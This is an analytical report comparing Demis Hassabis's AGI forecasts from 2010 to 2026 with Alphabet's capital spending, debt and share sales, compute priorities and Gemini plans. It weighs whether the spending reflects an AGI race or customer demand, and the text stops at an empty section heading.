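# Demis Hassabis's AGI forecasts compared with Alphabet's spending and product strategy

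## Hassabis's AGI forecasts from 2010 to 2026

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is the best-known AI scientist at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which owns the laboratory. In October 2026 he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, up from the $75 billion it first planned for 2025. It is not obvious whether this spending matches what Hassabis says about AGI, because a company might spend the same money to build AGI or to serve its customers and keep up with its rivals.

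Hassabis came to AI from chess, video games and neuroscience. He started DeepMind in 2010 with a business plan to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else, which he pitched to investors (McDowell, 2026). Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its own core AI research team and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Bove (2023) described the merger as a way to speed up progress towards AGI, while Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said it would help power the next generation of products. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

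A revealed belief is what a person or firm appears to expect, judging by their actions rather than their statements. For example, someone who says a river is harmless but moves their furniture upstairs reveals a belief that it might flood.

Hassabis has used this kind of argument against competitors. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, put to him a joke that no company with an advertising business model can be close to AGI. Hassabis called such plans "tells" and asked why people who claim that AGI is around the corner would bother with ads. The inference is weaker than it sounds, since a laboratory that expects AGI in three years still has to pay for its research until then. But the same test can fairly be applied to his own employer.

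### What Hassabis means by AGI

Hassabis has barely changed his definition of AGI, which is a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He explained on the podcast 20VC (transcript on Versolexis) that he uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. At Davos, he told Kantrowitz that it covers the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, as well as physical skill, where robots are still far behind people. He rejected OpenAI head Sam Altman's suggestion that the field has more or less passed AGI already and should now aim at superintelligence. For Hassabis, superintelligence means abilities that no human has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions, so Einstein's feats do not count. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects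 AGI Within Three Years* describes the "Einstein Test" he has proposed, which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915.

Continual learning was the first missing ability Hassabis listed at Davos. A large language model learns while its developers train it and then stays fixed. It can search the web during a conversation, but what it finds does not change the model. Long-term planning is also missing. People will spend four years on a degree for a job ten years away, but he said that current systems plan only over short periods. He also wants consistency. On 20VC he called today's models "jagged intelligences", which do very well on a question worded one way and can fail at something elementary when the wording changes, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like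 ten industrial revolutions*.

Another ability is scientific invention, which means coming up with a hypothesis as well as proving one. In January 2025, Hassabis asked whether a system that plays Go at championship level could have invented the game, Kantrowitz reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025). A year later, in a Davos discussion that the World Economic Forum transcribed, he still called scientific invention much harder than solving existing problems.

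How soon these gaps close depends partly on whether larger versions of existing methods will be enough. Hassabis has said they might be, but he leans towards needing one or two more big breakthroughs. The timing also depends on how much AI can speed up AI research. At Davos he thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than the natural sciences, because a machine can check the answer, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. By May 2026 he saw what he called "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents made engineers much more productive, though Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds that systems were not yet improving on their own. Nobody can schedule the solution to an open research problem, so his forecasts rest on a judgement about the pace of the whole field, and outsiders cannot check them against a timetable.

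### The dated record

Hassabis has mostly forecast AGI as a number of years away, so the year he predicts depends on when he spoke. The wording or date of some forecasts should also be treated carefully.

In March 2025 Hassabis told a briefing in London that many of the missing capabilities would come to the fore over five to ten years and that "we'll start moving towards" AGI (Burleigh 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*). The headlines were firmer than his words. For instance, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reported his remarks as a forecast that the first forms of AGI would emerge in that period.

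In June 2025 Hassabis told WIRED there was a 50% chance of AGI. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported a window of five to ten years from the same interview. His 20VC remark may be the one that 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) dates to April 2026. The October 2026 figure comes from Ben Cohen's interview with him in The Wall Street Journal, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

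Each calendar year below is the year Hassabis spoke plus the number of years he forecast. He made all the forecasts except the one from 2010, which came from his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

| Date | Forecast | Calendar years | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Legg: about 20 years | About 2030 | None | The Decoder |
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | By 2033 | None | Bove |
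| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | None | Kantrowitz |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years, to "start moving towards" AGI | 2030–2035 | None | Burleigh |
| June 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | 50% | Burleigh |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | None | Kantrowitz |
| January 2026 | "same kind of timeline" as before, which the moderator gave as the end of the decade | By about 2030 | 50%, in the moderator's words | World Economic Forum |
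| April 2026 | Within five years | By 2031 | "very good chance" | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | None | McDowell |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, with 2029 possible | 2029–2030 | None | Axios |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | None | Kanchwala |

Nearly all of Hassabis's forecast ranges for AGI include 2030. He describes his forecasts as steady. In WIRED he said that DeepMind was "dead on track", and on 20VC he said much the same about Legg's original twenty-year timeline.

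Hassabis gave a range of 2028–2030 in January 2025 and 2030–2035 in March, but the apparent delay is probably a difference of wording. In January he was answering a direct question about when AGI would arrive, while in March he described a period in which systems would begin to approach AGI and gave no arrival date.

Hassabis gave different timelines for AGI at Davos in January 2026. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him on stage that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he replied that he was still on about that timeline. He told Kantrowitz five to ten years. A 50% chance by 2030 does not fit with a window that opens in 2031, unless he was applying different standards for AGI. He may well have been, because he gave Kantrowitz the longer figure straight after adding elite athletes and robotics to his account of what AGI must match.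 Later in that interview he wondered aloud whether the timeline was two years or five, this time speaking loosely of AI as a transformative technology.

Hassabis's 50% estimate is the only numerical probability in the record, and there are two versions of it. If it covers the years to 2030, his median date for AGI is 2030. If it covers a five-to-ten-year window starting in 2025, the median is nearer 2035. His other forecasts are ranges with no stated confidence, so nobody will be able to score them properly. Even when he gave a margin of "plus or minus a year", he did not say how sure he was that the date would fall within it.

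In the spring of 2026, Hassabis's language about AGI changed more than his forecast date. In January he had dismissed talk of the singularity, a point beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life, as "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview. In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". Yet the date he gave at Stanford that week, 2030 give or take a year, was close to the one Legg had given in 2010. He explained the stronger language by saying that agents had become useful in ordinary work and that several things he had expected later were already arriving. He also told Axios that he had chosen provocative terms to make governments and economists prepare, which is some reason to doubt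 that his public phrasing directly reflects what he expects.

In October 2026, Hassabis moved his AGI forecast to 2028–2029, from the 2029–2031 he had given in May. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The new range is the first of his to end before 2030.

The apparent size of the change depends on the starting point. Press reports in October compared the new figure with "three to five years" from earlier in 2026. That is a fair conversion of what he said in May, although 澎湃新闻 wrongly attributed the phrase to the Stanford talk, where he named the year 2030. The date moved at least three years earlier in nine months compared with the five to ten years he gave at Davos, but it hardly moved compared with January 2025, when he gave a range of 2028–2030 that already included 2028–2029. Kanchwala calls the exact trajectory disputed for this reason. The safest reading is that he expected AGI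 around 2030 for most of the period, sometimes gave a later date when he applied the strictest standard, and by late 2026 had moved his central estimate about a year earlier.

### The August 2026 reshuffle

Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind when he gave his October forecast. On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that he would step down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described this as formalising a shift from daily management to AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Hassabis told staff he believed AGI was close. He also said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

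Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and does not have a separate chief executive title. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, he oversees the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, while Hassabis keeps an advisory role on models and research.

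The change came at a bad moment for Google. Nolan noted that the company's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure at the same time, and Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%. The change means that Hassabis made his most confident forecast as a senior adviser, when someone else was deciding what the laboratory would build next. None of this shows that Alphabet's leaders doubted his dates.

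As chief executive of DeepMind, Hassabis ran one division of Alphabet, but Pichai, the board and the finance chief set the company's capital budget. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* says that AGI will take computing power on a scale that only a few companies own, which gives Google leverage over him. He has an obvious interest in a large budget, and in April 2026 he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

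His public views also differ from the company's conduct, so it is hard to treat him as its spokesman. At Stanford he said that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps ten years later. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, said in the same conversation that Google's press team might not have been thrilled by the line about the singularity. Forecasts by Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin are more direct evidence of what Alphabet's leaders expected when they approved the spending.

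## What Alphabet spends on AI and how it pays for it

Alphabet's capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets, was $52.5 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai*. It rose to $91.4 billion in 2025, and Alphabet plans to spend $200 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure.

Alphabet gives investors an estimate of each year's capex, called guidance, and updates it on quarterly calls with analysts. It raised its guidance twice for 2025 and twice for 2026. The table lists the reasons that Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, gave on these calls, including Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and the July 2026 call, which AllMind transcribed. The October 2026 entry comes from *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

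| Date | Guidance | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $75 billion for 2025 | First plan for the year | PYMNTS |
| 23 July 2025 | About $85 billion for 2025 | More servers and faster construction, mainly for cloud customers | Alphabet |
| 29 October 2025 | $91–93 billion for 2025 | Cloud demand and growth opportunities across the company | Alphabet |
| 4 February 2026 | $175–185 billion for 2026 | Google DeepMind's models, Google's own services, cloud customers and smaller ventures | Alphabet |
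| 29 April 2026 | $180–190 billion for 2026 | Investment related to the Intersect acquisition | Alphabet |
| 22 July 2026 | $195–205 billion for 2026 | Faster delivery of capacity to meet demand | AllMind |
| 28 October 2026 | Unchanged | None needed | Gerut |

Alphabet ended up spending over a fifth more in 2025 than it first planned, and 74% more than in 2024.

Alphabet raised its capex guidance by $5 billion in April 2026 because it had bought Intersect, a developer of energy and data-centre projects, in March. Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists the $5.9 billion purchase as an acquisition, which is accounted for separately from capex. The extra $5 billion is therefore probably the cost of building Intersect's projects.

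The July increase was larger and surprised analysts. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) put their average estimate beforehand at $187.8 billion. Ashkenazi attributed the rise mainly to faster delivery, so Alphabet may have moved some of this spending forward from 2027, although it expects to spend more that year too.

Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September 2026. To meet its guidance, it needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year, which would be its highest quarterly spending yet.

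### What the money buys

About 60% of the investment goes on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. Alphabet gave this split in October 2025 and repeated it on the next three calls. In July 2025 the share for servers was two-thirds.

The servers contain AI chips, including Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's own TPUs. Alphabet can use this equipment to train new models or to run existing ones for customers, so the published split does not show how much it spends on research towards AGI. Google's newest TPUs come in one version for training and another for serving users, but the split does not list them separately.

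Data centres take years to build. When an analyst asked Pichai in February 2026 how Alphabet would close the gap between its computing capacity and demand, he replied that progress that year would depend on what the company had done in earlier years, and that the 2026 spending was for the future. Capex in a given year therefore reflects decisions that managers made earlier, and what they then expected to need.

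Capex also excludes much of Alphabet's AI spending, such as researchers' pay and electricity. In July 2026, Ashkenazi said the company would rent more capacity from other firms while it built its own.

### How Alphabet pays

Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash its businesses produce minus capex, was $73.3 billion in 2025. It has since turned negative, as the quarterly figures show. Those figures come from Alphabet's calls and from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

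| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Higher capex accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in free cash flow between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Lower cash from operations accounts for the rest. Items such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and unsold stock absorbed $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Part of the $17.4 billion was also spending on AI, because Alphabet began delivering complete TPU systems to customers in 2026 and builds them before it gets paid. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months.

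Profits have held up much better than cash, with operating income up 30% in the third quarter of 2026. This is because accounting rules spread the cost of an asset over its useful life through a charge called depreciation. In 2025 Alphabet recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation, less than a quarter of what it spent on capex. The charge is growing as new data centres open, and was 49% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

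Alphabet has borrowed heavily to cover the gap. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026. Ashkenazi told analysts that debt had been about $16 billion a year earlier. In the first half of 2026 the company issued $51.8 billion of notes, well over half of them in foreign currencies such as sterling, Swiss francs and yen. It issued another $28.7 billion in the third quarter.

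Alphabet has also gone from buying its own shares to selling new ones. It spent $11.5 billion on buybacks in the third quarter of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. On 1 June 2026 it announced $80 billion of share sales, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Alphabet, reports in *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) that the total grew to $84.75 billion when Alphabet set the prices, and to $90 billion when the banks running the sale used their options to buy more.

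The company had received much less than that by the end of June. Its quarterly filing shows $49.5 billion:

- $20.5 billion from a public sale of ordinary shares
- $19.0 billion from preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend and later convert into ordinary shares
- $10.0 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

The other $40 billion is the maximum size of an "at-the-market" programme, which lets Alphabet sell shares gradually on the stock exchange. Alphabet had sold none by 30 June. It intends to use most of the proceeds to pay taxes that fall due when employees receive their shares, rather than to fund data centres, although this frees up other cash.

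Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. It probably sold them through the at-the-market programme, since Ashkenazi had said in July that the company planned no other equity sales. Alphabet would then have received about $62 billion in total by the end of September. Gerut's figure of $84.8 billion raised in June includes the whole programme, although Alphabet had not yet sold all of those shares.

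Alphabet had ample money when it sold the shares. At the end of June it held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, including some of the proceeds. Ashkenazi said the company first uses cash from operations, then considers debt, and had turned to equity to keep its balance sheet strong. Alphabet could have avoided selling shares by building more slowly, so the sale suggests that its leaders were confident the computing capacity would pay off, though it doesn't show whether they expected the returns to come from AGI or from ordinary customers.

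### Commitments beyond 2026

Alphabet has also signed contracts that commit it to future payments. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts the commitments in the October filing at $1.08 trillion, some of them stretching past 2031. He lists three main kinds:

- **Purchase commitments** of $924.4 billion, for things like chips, servers, electricity and video rights.
- **Leases that have not started** of $130.5 billion, for data centres and energy.
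- **Backstops and guarantees** of $98.5 billion, under which Alphabet would pay for other companies' data centres and power equipment if the tenants failed to.

These add up to $1.15 trillion, so the $1.08 trillion total must leave something out or count it differently. The total is not a forecast of capex, because video rights and parts for TPU systems that Alphabet will sell to customers are not capex, and Alphabet may never have to pay out on the backstops.

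Alphabet's purchase commitments were $811.0 billion at the end of June, of which $200.7 billion was short-term, and rose by $113 billion in the next three months. They are better evidence of long-term plans than annual guidance, because Alphabet can revise guidance at the next earnings call but may have to pay to get out of a contract.

### Investors' reaction in October 2026

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, after it published its third-quarter results. Gerut reports that this cut the company's market value by more than $280 billion. That figure is based on after-hours prices, which reflect lighter trading than closing prices do.

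Investors had several reasons to sell. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, pointed to Google Search, whose growth had slowed from 17% to 12%, below the 15% analysts expected. The technology analyst Luke Lango thought investors were selling because Alphabet was funding its data centres with shareholders' money, which he called a "how do we pay for it" problem. Alphabet had not changed its capex guidance that day, so the fall in its share price is weak evidence of what investors thought about the size of the spending.

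### Where the $300 billion figure for 2027 comes from

Alphabet has not given a capex figure for 2027. It said in April 2026, and again in July, that capex would "significantly increase" compared with 2026. In October Ashkenazi again put off giving details.

Gerut nonetheless writes that capex is expected to rise to $300 billion in 2027. A reader could easily mistake this figure for company guidance, because Gerut reports in the same sentence that Alphabet confirmed its 2026 forecast and cites no source there for the 2027 figure.

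Analysts were already estimating similar numbers in July. *Alphabet earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put their average estimate for 2027 at $263.3 billion. The broker Pepperstone's *Alphabet Q2 earnings preview* reported that several analysts had raised their projections to $308 billion. 李's *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调* reported that Deutsche Bank had raised its estimate from $250 billion to about $325 billion, and that another analyst, Robert Castellano, expected Alphabet to stand by its statements that 2027 spending would approach $300 billion. But when an analyst asked about the 2027 increase on the April call, Ashkenazi said the number would come on a future call.

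The $300 billion is therefore best described as an analysts' estimate. It would be a 50% increase on 2026.

### Guidance compared with Hassabis's forecasts

The next table sets each change in guidance beside the most recent AGI forecast from Hassabis.

| Guidance date | Change in guidance | Hassabis's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2025 plan up 13% | Five to ten years (June 2025) |
| October 2025 | 2025 plan up another 7–9% | Five to ten years (June 2025) |
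| February 2026 | 2026 plan about double 2025 spending | Five to ten years, or 50% by the end of the decade (January 2026) |
| April 2026 | 2026 plan up $5 billion | Within five years (April 2026) |
| July 2026 | 2026 plan up $15 billion | 2030, plus or minus a year (May 2026) |
| October 2026 | No change | Two to three years (October 2026) |

In 2025 Alphabet raised its spending plan by over a fifth while Hassabis's AGI forecast stayed at five to ten years. In 2026 the two seem to move together, because the plan grew to more than double 2025 spending as his forecast got shorter.

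The order of events weakens the case for a link between Hassabis's forecasts and Alphabet's spending. Taking the middle of each range, Alphabet announced about $89 billion of the $109 billion increase over 2025 in February, weeks after Hassabis gave his five-to-ten-year forecast at Davos. Later rises added $20 billion, including $5 billion for Intersect. The guidance did not change when Hassabis shortened his forecast to two to three years in October, but that is not strong evidence against a link, since the year was nearly over and any response would show up in the 2027 budget.

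Six dates are too few to show a causal link between Hassabis's forecasts and Alphabet's spending, especially when customer demand was also rising. Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts grew in every quarter between July 2025 and October 2026, so it matches the spending at least as well as the forecasts do. Better AI models could also have raised spending by bringing in more customers, while making Hassabis more optimistic. Or the spending could have affected the forecasts, because Hassabis has named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, and a laboratory that is about to get much more of it has reason to expect faster progress. These explanations would be easier to separate if demand had fallen while Alphabet kept building, but that has not happened in this period.

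## The case that Alphabet is spending to reach AGI

How Alphabet rations its computing capacity is better evidence of its motives than the size of its budget. The company had less capacity in 2026 than it could use, so each server it gave Google DeepMind for research left one fewer to rent to customers.

Pichai says the laboratory gets scarce capacity first, even though Alphabet is losing cloud revenue for lack of capacity, has negative free cash flow and has sold shares to raise money. A company that cared only about near-term profit would give that capacity to whoever paid most for it. Sergey Brin, one of the two founders who control the company's votes, works on Gemini and has told staff that they are in the final race to AGI. If AI speeds up AI research, a laboratory with an early lead could pull further ahead, which would be a reason to spend heavily before the revenue arrives.

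### Who gets scarce computing capacity

In April 2026 an analyst asked Pichai how Alphabet chooses between internal and external projects when it cannot supply them all. Pichai said he starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, because those models are the foundation for everything else the company does. Long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud come after that. He also said Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand.

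On Alphabet's July 2026 call, Pichai twice gave the same order of priorities, this time using the term AGI. When an analyst asked how he balances outside demand for TPUs against Google's own needs, he said the first priority was having enough to compete at the frontier of AGI development. When another analyst asked about the trade-off between Search, model training and Cloud, he again took AGI development as the baseline and put the core products and Cloud after it.

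Alphabet's response to the shortage fits this order, because neither step it took required the laboratory to give up computing power. It planned to rent capacity from other firms for some very large cloud customers, although this would temporarily reduce Cloud's profit margin. It also began placing TPUs in customers' own data centres, which Pichai described as a way to keep more of Google's capacity for developing frontier models and running its own services.

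However, Pichai defended the rentals on commercial grounds. He said a costly six-month deal could be worthwhile if it kept a customer who would bring attractive returns over several years. He did not say whether Alphabet had considered taking capacity from DeepMind.

Outsiders also cannot check Pichai's account of what Alphabet does against records of who used which servers. He was speaking to investors who worried that Google was falling behind on models, so he had a reason to stress research. Even his admission about lost cloud revenue was partly good news, since it meant demand was strong. Still, he listed the priorities in the same order in three answers over two calls, so it is unlikely that he misspoke.

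### Why Google wants a larger model

Pichai said in July that Google had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data, and the result is a base model that developers then train further for particular uses. He said the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models, and that Google was putting a lot of its computing power into building one.

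This is some of the best evidence for the AGI reading, because Google's customers were asking for Gemini Flash, a cheaper and faster series. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" and said demand for it was very strong. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models* suggests that a frontier model probably matters for the AGI race but less for everyday uses across Google's products.

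But Alphabet also had a commercial reason to build Gemini 4. Pichai acknowledged that Google needed to improve at agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks with little supervision. Businesses pay for this, and an analyst had asked how Google would catch up with its competitors in it. Pichai also said Google would build a rapid series of later releases on Gemini 4. A company with no interest in AGI might therefore have trained the same model. The decision shows that Alphabet expected larger models to be more capable, which is a weaker belief than expecting AGI by a particular date.

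### Brin's role and the founders' control

Brin, who co-founded Google, gave up his executive role at Alphabet in 2019. He returned to technical work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and became closely involved with Gemini. Hassabis said in 2026 that Brin was programming and helping the lab secure resources.

In February 2025 The New York Times reported on a memo Brin had sent to staff working on Gemini. He wrote that the "final race to AGI" was under way and that Google could win it, but would have to work much harder. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the sweet spot of productivity.

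The memo is useful evidence because Brin wrote it for employees, not investors. But a manager might also write such a memo to make people work harder, and longer hours cost Alphabet much less than data centres do. Some of the memo was about ordinary product problems, such as Brin's complaint that Google put too many filters in its products and did not trust its users.

Brin has much more formal power than Hassabis. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet had 5,868 million Class A and 835 million Class B shares in July 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, so Class B shares had about 59% of the votes. Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares, and in recent years have together held slightly more than half of all votes.

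This means the founders can choose the board if they vote together, and other shareholders can't force them to cut spending. Selling shares to pay for data centres hardly weakens their voting power. The public offering and the sale to Berkshire Hathaway in June 2026 created about 43 million Class A shares, which added 0.3% to the total number of votes. But Brin does not have a majority without Page, and controlling the board is different from setting the annual budget. The only direct evidence here linking Brin to the laboratory's resources is Hassabis's remark about help his own laboratory received.

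### When Brin and Pichai expected AGI

In mid-2025, Brin and Pichai both gave rough dates for AGI. At Google's developer conference in May, an interviewer asked Brin and Hassabis whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. Brin also said that Google intended Gemini to be the first AGI. In June, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected AGI slightly after 2030, though he thought the exact definition mattered less than how dramatic progress would be by then.

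Both forecasts put AGI within or close to the expected life of a server that Alphabet starts using in 2026. The company generally spreads the cost of a server over six years, so it expects one that starts work in 2026 to last until about 2032.

However, the forecasts do not explain why Alphabet's annual spending plan more than doubled over the following year. Unless both men had become much more optimistic, most of the increase must have had another cause, such as customer demand or better evidence that larger models were worth building. Neither man gave a probability for his date, so it is also impossible to work out how much spending his forecast would have justified.

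### Whether AI is speeding up Google's research

AI that helps build better AI would strengthen the case for spending early. Each new model could shorten work on the next, so a lab that got ahead might stay ahead. Brin made a version of this argument in his memo. He expected AGI to arrive when AI began improving itself, at first with a lot of human help, and concluded that coding ability mattered most.

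Google has reported large gains from AI in some of its software work. Pichai said in July that a Chrome team was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by using AI to restructure its code. This was one project chosen as an example, and restructuring existing code is easier to specify and check than deciding which research idea to try.

The evidence on AI research itself was weaker. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) described an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

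Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory day to day, sounded more confident a month later. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Both statements may be true. AI could help Google release models more often without making capabilities improve faster from year to year. Progress might also have slowed without AI's help, in which case a steady trend would hide its contribution. But the October report deserves more weight, because it includes measurements and Google had little to gain from playing down its own progress.

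The Gemini 4 Argon result matters more to the spending question than the dispute over self-improvement does. It suggests that Google could still get better models by using more computing power, whether or not AI was speeding up the research. That would give a company aiming for AGI a reason to keep building, but so would competition for customers. Kavukcuoglu's remark came after Alphabet had set its 2026 budget, so it is more relevant to the company's 2027 plans.

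### What "AGI development" means

When Pichai says that AGI development comes first, he may only mean that Google has to keep up with the best models. In April he put training frontier models first, and in July AGI development. He treated the two as the same thing and did not describe a separate AGI programme with its own computing budget.

Pichai also said in July that how much computing power this baseline requires depends on where the model frontier moves. Competitors help set that frontier, so if they released better models, Google would need to spend more to keep up, even if its leaders still expected AGI at the same time. Alphabet also gives a commercial purpose in its quarterly filing, which describes the company's central research as developing the frontier models that "serve our businesses".

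Someone who thinks Alphabet is spending to reach AGI can reply that the distinction makes little practical difference. If Hassabis is right that larger versions of existing methods might be enough for AGI, training a better general model both brings Alphabet closer to AGI and helps it win customers. This is a fair reply, but it means that Pichai's statements are not evidence for one motive over the other.

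Spending on research that does little for current products would be better evidence that Alphabet is trying to reach AGI. For example, Alphabet could reserve a large share of its computing power for continual learning, one of the abilities Hassabis says AI still needs to reach AGI, and keep doing so even if the work had not improved Gemini for several years. Alphabet does not publish its research budget in enough detail to check for this.

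### How much goes to shared AI research

AGI development can also have first claim on computing power without getting the largest share. In the same July answer in which he put AGI development first, Pichai said that computing power was "primarily going" to running Google's core products for consumers and businesses.

Alphabet does not publish Google DeepMind's share of its spending. The closest figure in its accounts is the operating loss for "Alphabet-level activities", which mainly reflects shared AI research and development. That loss was $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 7% of the company's total costs of $79.0 billion.

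The loss needs a small adjustment before it can stand for a cost. Alphabet uses financial contracts to protect its revenue from changes in exchange rates, and it records the gains and losses on them in this line. Removing them gives the underlying costs, in billions of dollars:

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 3.37 | 5.79 |
| Currency hedging gain or loss on revenue | −0.11 | 0.11 |
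| Underlying costs | 3.26 | 5.90 |
| Alphabet's total costs | 65.16 | 79.03 |
| Underlying costs as a share of total | 5.0% | 7.5% |

These costs grew by 81% in a year, while Alphabet's total costs grew by 21%. This suggests that shared AI research, though still a small part of the company's spending, was taking up a larger share of it, as one would expect if Alphabet were spending to reach AGI.

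The line includes some costs unrelated to AI. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists philanthropy, severance pay, reductions in office space, and some finance, personnel and legal costs, including certain fines. Alphabet recorded the $1.5 billion of damages awarded to the shopping site PriceRunner under Google Services, so that charge did not affect the comparison.

The line also leaves out a lot of AI work. Alphabet divides the cost of its data centres among the businesses that use them, so it counts the cost of answering questions in Search under Google Services and the cost of running models for cloud customers under Google Cloud. It reports the costs of Waymo, its self-driving car company, under Other Bets.

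Timing makes the figure harder to compare with capex. If Alphabet bought $12 billion of servers for DeepMind alone, it would normally spread the cost over six years, recording about $500 million a quarter once the servers were ready to use. Alphabet could therefore be well into a rapid build-up for research before much of the cost appeared in this line.

The 7% figure doesn't measure DeepMind's share of computing power either. Alphabet's total costs include $16.2 billion in payments to partners that send it traffic or carry its ads, as well as marketing and the salaries of people who don't work on AI. The accounts also don't show the cloud revenue that Alphabet gave up by reserving capacity for research.

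Depreciation roughly indicates how much new equipment goes to research. Alphabet's depreciation was $4.1 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Research and development accounted for $1.1 billion of this increase, or about 27%. Most of the rest went into the cost of providing products and services.

That 27% is probably an upper limit for DeepMind's share of the increase, because it covers all of Alphabet's research and development, including work on Search, YouTube and Cloud. It includes only equipment already in use, so the data centres still under construction could have a different split.

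## The case that Alphabet is spending to serve customers and keep up with rivals

Alphabet tells investors it is building data centres because customers want more computing capacity than it can supply. By October 2026 Google Cloud had contracts for $561 billion in future revenue, and it expected to earn more than half of that within two years. Demand on this scale would give Alphabet a reason to build even if nobody there expected AGI.

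However, one AI developer, Anthropic, may account for over a third of those contracts, and hopes of AGI may have motivated some of its orders. Alphabet also has reason to spend to protect Search, which brings in half of its revenue, now that people can ask chatbots instead.

### Demand for Google Cloud

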